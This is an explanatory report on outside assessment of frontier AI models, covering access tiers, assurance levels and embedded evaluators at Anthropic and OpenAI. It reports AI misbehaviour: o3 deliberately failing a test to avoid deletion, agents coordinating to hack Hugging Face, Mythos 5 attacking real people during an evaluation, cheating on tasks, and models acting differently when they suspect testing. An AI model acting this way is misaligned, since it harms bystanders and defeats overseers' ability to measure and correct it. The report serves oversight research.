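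METR considers periodic assessments like this one much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at its public release. An assessment of the whole company can include unreleased models, the staff's use of agents and the monitoring of those agents. A ten-day test of one model is unlikely to reveal any of these.

### What developers want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, set out its members' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It sees three uses for assessors: confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It stresses that assessors complement internal safety work rather than replace it.

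Outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings by rerunning its tests, or only by reviewing their design. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead. It adopted some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others.

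The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. This saves scarce effort, but the judgment that a model is far from the threshold will often rest on the developer's own tests. If those tests understate the risk, a model that needs a thorough outside assessment may get only limited confirmation.

Developers also want assessors to prove that they can keep secrets before receiving any, and to receive only the minimum information necessary. The concern about security is reasonable. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The demand for minimal information is harder to reconcile with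 METR's statement that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would require more information from the developer, more time and more tests.

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, deals mostly with method. It asks assessors to state which kind of claim they are testing, because each needs a different setup:

- To find out what a model can do, use the best harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
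- To compare models, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use a common harness or a fixed set of them.
- To test safeguards, imitate the strongest credible attacker.

Reports should also explain how the assessor checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, the estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR disqualified successes that came from cheating.

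This advice is sound, but some of it also serves OpenAI's interests. The company wants every capability assessor to run its models at least once through Codex, its own product, and proposes the open-source version of Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents. A competitor's models may not perform at their best in a harness built around OpenAI's. The playbook also does not address how assessors should test whether a model is misaligned, which is the hardest part of assessing loss of control.

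### Where assessors differ

Assessors disagree about what counts as good evidence about misalignment. Apollo Research builds scenarios in which a model has a reason to deceive and observes what it does. METR's Frontier Risk Report gave little weight to staged demonstrations or standard tests of misbehaviour and relied more on incidents from real use. A staged test can isolate one cause and be repeated hundreds of times, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. Real incidents avoid much of that problem, but the assessor sees only those that somebody noticed and chose to share. Both approaches are worth funding because they probably miss different things.

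Cotra, who is more sceptical, argues that even when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to game the tests. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that safety standards need not rest on judgements that nobody else can examine. The reviews of Anthropic's reports partly support her point. Outsiders can follow METR's criticism of the 16-person survey step by step because METR published the details, but reviews are much harder to follow when the decisive evidence is confidential.

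### Too few assessors and too little time

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. METR's recent output gives an idea of the strain. Between 1 September and 9 November 2026, it published six pieces of work concerning Anthropic: three model evaluations, two reviews of risk-report sections and a study of research acceleration.

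METR's evaluations have long focused on a few developers. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, leaving out those on the Mythos models. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three tested Chinese models without the developers' involvement. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but the list includes no evaluations of individual Google, Meta or xAI models.

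Newcomers can't quickly fill the gap. Developers won't trust a new assessor with an unreleased model until the assessor has secure systems, vetted staff and a record of keeping secrets. The assessor also needs tests that the latest models haven't mastered, and those are becoming expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

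If time horizons double every four months, they become eight times as long in a year. When three skilled people attempt each new task to establish its difficulty, a 25-hour task takes 75 hours of their time. A year later, a task that is equally hard for the best models of the day would take 600 hours. Assessors would need less time-consuming ways to estimate difficulty, or they would have to make do with fewer long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons show how unreliable an estimate can be when it depends on only a few long tasks.

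More testing days would help with elicitation but would not supply the missing tasks. An assessor can write tasks before the model arrives, but only with steady funding between engagements and some idea of what the next model will be able to do.

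## What an assessor must see, and how much a result then proves

Extra testing days help an assessor little if they can't see the information needed to answer the question. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer could provide. They wrote it partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means.

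### The model, the information and the time

Their taxonomy separates access to the model, information about the model, and time to use both.

They define black-box access more broadly than most. It can include earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and the ability to switch safety filters off, because the tester still only sends and reads text. Gray-box access adds fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own examples. It also adds *log-probabilities*, which record the probability the model assigned to each word of an answer, and some *activations*, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. White-box access lets the tester read and change all of the activations and train the model towards any goal. Other authors define these levels differently, and often count the chain of thought as gray-box. A claim that an assessor had "gray-box access"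 therefore means little without a list of what the assessor could do.

An assessor needs information about the model's training data, the set-up in which customers use it, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For its own tests, the least it can give is an assurance without evidence, such as OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The most it can give is full reports and transcripts, which would let the assessor see whether a low score on questions about pathogens reflected a real limit of the model or too little effort in testing.

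Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 in 2026, which was an improvement but still half of the Code's figure.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

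| Level | Model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only version | Excluded training topics, system prompt, outline of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | Test methods, tool configurations | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in abilities |
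| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full test reports, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result |

By this standard, a ten-day test falls short of the lowest level, however good the rest of the access is. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

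Developers have reasons for caution. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and a leaked report on weak filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this access through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers, or in a supervised room at their offices. Financial auditors and drug inspectors already work under similar rules. But these precautions take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

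### Why prompts alone can miss a danger

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on prompts in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The taxonomy, which Casper also co-wrote, summarises the paper's main points. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a black-box result depends heavily on which ones the tester thought of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. A six-letter trigger could be any of about 309 million strings.

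Rare answers cause a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses a question about a pathogen 9,999 times out of 10,000 and gives a usable protocol the other time. A tester who can only read replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the protocol once. A tester who can also see log-probabilities can calculate, in a single pass, how likely the model is to produce a known protocol. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the true chance of a dangerous answer is higher, but even this lower bound may be high enough to cause concern.

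Safety training may teach a model to withhold an ability without removing it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can sometimes bring the ability back, so a tester who doesn't fine-tune the model may mistake a trained refusal for inability.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds an argument based on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, more prompts of the same kind will only produce more good behaviour.

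Apollo and OpenAI tested whether such suspicions matter by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspicion themselves. The result also means that an ordinary test of o3 could have missed nearly half of the covert actions the model would have taken if it hadn't suspected a test. An outsider with standard black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

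Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on models that suspect they are being tested but don't write it down. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's activations in 6.5 per cent of cases, but the model wrote it down in only 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with evaluation awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

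Apollo therefore wants assessors to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside assessors to be able to do the same. Apollo is an assessor and stands to benefit, but its request for equal tools is reasonable, because Anthropic's figures depend on its own reading of the activations, which an outsider could check only with the access Apollo is asking for.

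### Three simulated audits

All of this suggests that more access is better, but it doesn't show how much better, or whether a cheaper substitute would be enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effect of access in three simulated audits. In each, they knew the right answer in advance and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and the probe's size, their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

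| | Fairness | Manipulated evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | The gap between two groups in the model's average output | Whether the answer the developer passed on really came from that query | Whether the language model was lying |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, summary of log-probabilities, activations at six depths |
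| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness audit, a larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which anyone can collect. Looking inside the model is therefore a poor substitute for more queries. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another. An auditor who averages the answers to 100 queries, half from each group, gets an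 estimate of the 15-point gap with a standard error of about 10 points. Cutting that error to 1 point takes 10,000 queries.

The audit for manipulated evidence simulated a dishonest developer. For example, the auditor asks how the model treats a loan applicant, and the model rejects the applicant. The developer finds a very similar applicant whom the model approves with about the same confidence, and reports that approval instead. A probe given only the approval could do no better than guess whether the response had been swapped, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries.

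Goyal and colleagues scored this audit and the next by the chance that the probe would rate a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On average, access to the raw score behind the approval raised the detection score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the layer nearest the input by 0.05, and the middle layer by almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still carried traces of which applicant the model had actually processed. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

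For examples of lies, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a language model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple factual statements. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

| Average detection score | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
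|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe scored slightly higher when given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts than when given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each further layer added at most 0.01 to the score. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule that suited one model could be too lax for another.

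The researchers then tested the trained probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training set. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure to avoid harm changed the answer it gave in neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about the same as chance. Scores on these lies were highest when the probe had only the log-probabilities, and fell as it was given more of the model's internals. More transcripts often lowered scores too. A probe given more information probably learnt the peculiarities of the lies in its training set instead of something common to all lies.

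### How far the results carry over

Each model in the fairness and manipulation audits had five inputs, three small hidden layers and 865 parameters in total. The largest probe in the fairness audit was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. No assessor of a frontier model will have a probe that large relative to the model being assessed, so the finding that a bigger probe helps with fairness may not apply to frontier models.

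Computing power also has a different use in a dangerous-capability test, where it lets the audited model make longer attempts. When the British institute raised the token limit in a simulated cyberattack, the model performed much better. The small gains from larger probes therefore don't justify giving assessors a smaller computing budget.

The lie-detection audit is closer to real work because it used language models with up to 72 billion parameters. But these models were well behind the frontier by late 2026, and most of their lies were ones they had been instructed to tell. An assessor looking for a model that deceives on its own initiative would have no labelled examples of such deception to train a probe on. This resembles the test on unfamiliar lies, where the probes did badly. It also weakens Apollo's case somewhat, because activations may be harder for a model to disguise than words,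 but they only help if the assessor knows what to look for.

Goyal and colleagues say their curves do not represent all audit tasks. Each score is also a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But their contour charts plot whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, which inflates the results just as picking the best of many variants inflates a leaderboard score.

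The more general finding that different questions need different resources probably holds for frontier models too. Charnock and colleagues argue that the parts of access can't replace one another, while Goyal and colleagues found that they sometimes can: on Mistral, enough transcripts made up for having no access to the hidden layers. Both can be right, because finding a hidden backdoor is a very different task from estimating an average over many outputs. A developer that refuses to share activations could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but extra queries would be of little use to an auditor who suspected the developer of swapping the answers.

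### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outside investigators uneven access when they examined the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues report that this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

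The outside investigation also covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its edition of the same report, gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. On either account the investigation covered nothing after 13 July, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own report for the days that followed, which include much of what an outsider would want to know about the company's response.

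California law gave the investigators little leverage. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 narrowly defines the incidents developers must report, focusing on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in began during an evaluation, and the law did not require the developer to report it.

The investigators still produced a 91-page analysis. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Good records and a few days were evidently enough to work out who did what and when.

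Records are less useful for explaining why the agents attacked. The investigators inferred that the agents did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, but without access to the model they couldn't test this by recreating the situation, changing one detail and seeing whether the agents still attacked.

The British institute could do this after a security incident of its own that same month. During one of its cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model again in simulated versions of the evaluation. As it had in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack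 would harm real people. The repeat runs make an honest mistake a much less convincing explanation than it might have seemed to someone with only the original logs.

The institute had better access than METR, but its work was less independent because it was investigating its own incident. An investigator needs both access and independence. One proposal for providing both is to use embedded evaluators, who would already be inside the company when something went wrong.

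### What the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must accept without checking, whereas access levels describe what a developer gives the auditor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
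| AAL-2 | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

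At AAL-1, an auditor checking the developer's claim that its model gave novices no advantage in a laboratory trial reads the report of the trial, interviews a few key people and tests the model for perhaps three weeks. This can reveal an obvious gap between the developer's policy and its paperwork. But if the developer ran a second trial that went badly and didn't mention it, the auditor would probably never know.

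An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and compares a statistical signature of the released model with that of the tested one. These checks are good at catching carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they depend on sampling. If 5 of a company's 200 internal test results are wrong and the auditor repeats 10 at random, the auditor has a 77 per cent chance of missing all 5.

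At AAL-3 the auditor can examine anything, for years, and gets a running account of how the company uses its chips, in which a large secret training run would leave a gap. AAL-4 is designed for a company that will cheat if it can. It adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level of suspicion from arms control, and think that verifying an agreement between the United States and China might eventually require AAL-4.

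In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-2 feasible within months given investment, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The Hugging Face investigation fits neither level well. The investigators worked inside the company on a serious incident, which is more than many AAL-1 audits would involve, but they could not query the model, which even AAL-1 allows.

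### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

Deep access still doesn't guarantee a useful finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the access companies promised in September produces useful results. An assessor could spend a month inside a company and find no problems, either because there are none or because the tests could not have detected them. A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have failed the tests.

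Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models.

| Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 82% |
| 60% | 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

If a test catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models, a bad result raises the estimated risk from 20 to 60 per cent, while a clean one lowers it only to 16 per cent. Weak tests can therefore justify stopping a release but provide little support for going ahead with one.

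Assessors seldom know which row of the table describes their situation. One way to find out is to plant a flaw in a model and see which assessors find it. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. A team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but a team limited to prompts did not. A few teams and one model can't establish a general detection rate, and a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. But the public would learn more about how much an assessor's clean result proves from repeated exercises of this kind than from a list of the documents the assessor read.

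**Weak elicitation.** Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, so they find only what existing tools can detect. Brundage and colleagues' example of an honest AAL-1 conclusion is that, within three weeks and using prompts, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Shortening this to "the model can't assist with cyberattacks" would drop those qualifications and claim more than the auditors found.

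Models may also underperform deliberately. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy think tank, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score. This shows that a model can score poorly on a test it is able to pass, though the situation was contrived and doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

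**Evaluation awareness.** The British institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 alignment tests on such a model and sees no misbehaviour. If all 1,000 runs reflected how the model acts unobserved, the assessor could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves less than 0.3 per cent of the time. If the assessor can count only the 40 runs in which the model did not consider whether it was being evaluated, the limit rises to about 7 per cent.

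Keeping all 1,000 runs is too optimistic, but discarding the 960 suspicious ones is probably too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would. Some of the remaining 40 may also involve suspicion that the model never wrote down. The assessor can narrow the range with an experiment like the one Apollo ran on o3, but only if the developer allows it.

Evaluation awareness weakens bad results less than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an attack in a simulation as important evidence even if the developer objects that the model knew nobody would be hurt, since Mythos 5 reached that belief by invalid reasoning and had acted on it against real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

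After a test, a developer can change how a system behaves without changing the model's weights, for example by connecting a new tool, loosening a filter, or sending some customers' questions to a different model at busy times. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Assessors need longer tests for other reasons, but the developer may keep training the model during them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A statistical signature can confirm that the weights are the same, but the assessor also needs to know about the filters, tools and instructions around them.

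An assessment can miss risks outside its scope. A company may have dozens of models and variants, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-behaved model and treats it as typical. Risks can also arise when safe parts are combined. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one chat may still complete every step if a user spreads the steps over several chats, or if an agent splits them into tasks that look harmless.

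Security is the easiest of these gaps to overlook, because an assessor who tests the public product does not examine the servers that store the weights. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. If filters helped a model pass every pathogen test, someone who stole its weights could run it without those filters.

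## Evaluators inside the companies and control over what they publish

An assessor given a finished model for ten days can't find out whether a filter was off for a month, or whether the developer ran a second novice trial that went badly. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can consult at least some of the people and records that could provide those answers. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example whether monitors cover every place where the company runs its agents.

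The companies have promised these evaluators "employee-like access", a phrase with no agreed definition. An employee of a software company can usually search shared documents, read internal chat and ask whoever wrote a piece of code what it does. An evaluator with that freedom might hear of the second trial in casual conversation, while one restricted to a list of approved documents and colleagues would hear of it only if the company had put it on the list.

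### The comparison with bank supervisors

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving evaluators employee-like access. He called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI development. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how Anthropic trains its models and the finished products. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

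In the United States, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency monitor the largest banks year-round, and some work in the banks' offices. But these examiners have powers that no AI evaluator has. A bank can't withhold its records from them or make them leave, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison partly for this reason. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last point holds as long as the arrangement is voluntary. METR could still be a partial check, since Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after an awkward finding, but only if the public learned what had happened.

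Bank examiners publish very little. American rules treat most of their findings as confidential, and a bank generally may not disclose even its own rating. Examiners can work this way because their agencies can act on a finding without making it public. An embedded evaluator can't order a company to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can tell other people. A company's control over what the evaluator publishes therefore matters much more than it would in banking.

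### What the companies promised

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, published six days later, cites Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as also calling for embedded evaluators.

The White House accord at the end of the month committed companies to less. By Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting them into its offices. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hoped the pilot would be a step towards it.

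More than 100 people signed the Forum's letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its five minimum conditions are:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and have full editorial control.
- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
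- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

In some ways this is more than employee-like access. Few employees can contact the board directly, and a company can dismiss an employee whose conclusions it dislikes.

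### What the assessors got

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators were SecureBio and Accenture, and it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

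A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Time and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Eleven weeks; internal records, benchmark scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews |
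| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer's controls | Six staff for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs, through the model's internal workings | Researchers embedded in the company, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
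| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw chain of thought |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The pilot covers at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. It intends to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

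Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The results for the first three depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, finding no attempts in months of internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none.

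Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes earlier joint research with OpenAI that makes the claim about training worth testing. Apollo found that as reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to want over users' instructions. A ten-day test of the final model might reveal this behaviour, but an assessor needs the training checkpoints to find out when it started.

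Apollo Research's design, set out in September, is to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims. METR has more freedom in its work on OpenAI's training run, because within the run and the agreed access it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns. This is closer to what Cotra recommends, since it lets an investigator pursue a problem that nobody had thought to make a claim about. The advantage of Apollo's approach is that a reader can tell at the end whether each claim was confirmed or refuted.

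Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. It may be the most directly useful of the four to OpenAI, but it does the least to inform the public.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

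A company has fair reasons to keep outsiders from browsing its internal chat, which probably contains customers' data, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety. But employees also mention problems there before anyone writes a report about them. Assessors who read only finished documents will mostly learn about problems the company has already recognised.

### When an employee wants to talk

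Apollo may interview employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests that it is correct or Apollo has its own independent evidence.

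Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list wants to tell Apollo that a monitor failed for a weekend and that nobody checked what the agents did in that time. The engineer has to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation. If they talk, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and report what it finds, subject to redaction. If the records don't settle it, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

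The attestation rule is defensible because a casual remark may be wrong or out of date, and the rule lets the company correct it before publication. The approval rule is harder to defend, because the employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to tell their employer they want to share it. That rule also conflicts with the Forum's condition that evaluators should have candid and direct conversations with staff.

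### What the companies can remove

| Arrangement | What the company can take out | What the assessor can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | On request, confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
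| Transluce at OpenAI | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

These terms let assessors draw their own conclusions but give companies control over which evidence assessors can publish. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But a company that can remove any non-public information can remove almost everything an embedded evaluator went inside to find, far more than the Forum's letter would protect as critical interests.

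At OpenAI, Transluce can contest a redaction, first with its contact at the company and then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. All of these people belong to OpenAI or its foundation, but the committee is separate from the managers who want to ship the model.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This may be the most serious restriction in the agreement, since according to Apollo some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise during internal use. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its testers, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce couldn't tell the public.

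### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first big test of such terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

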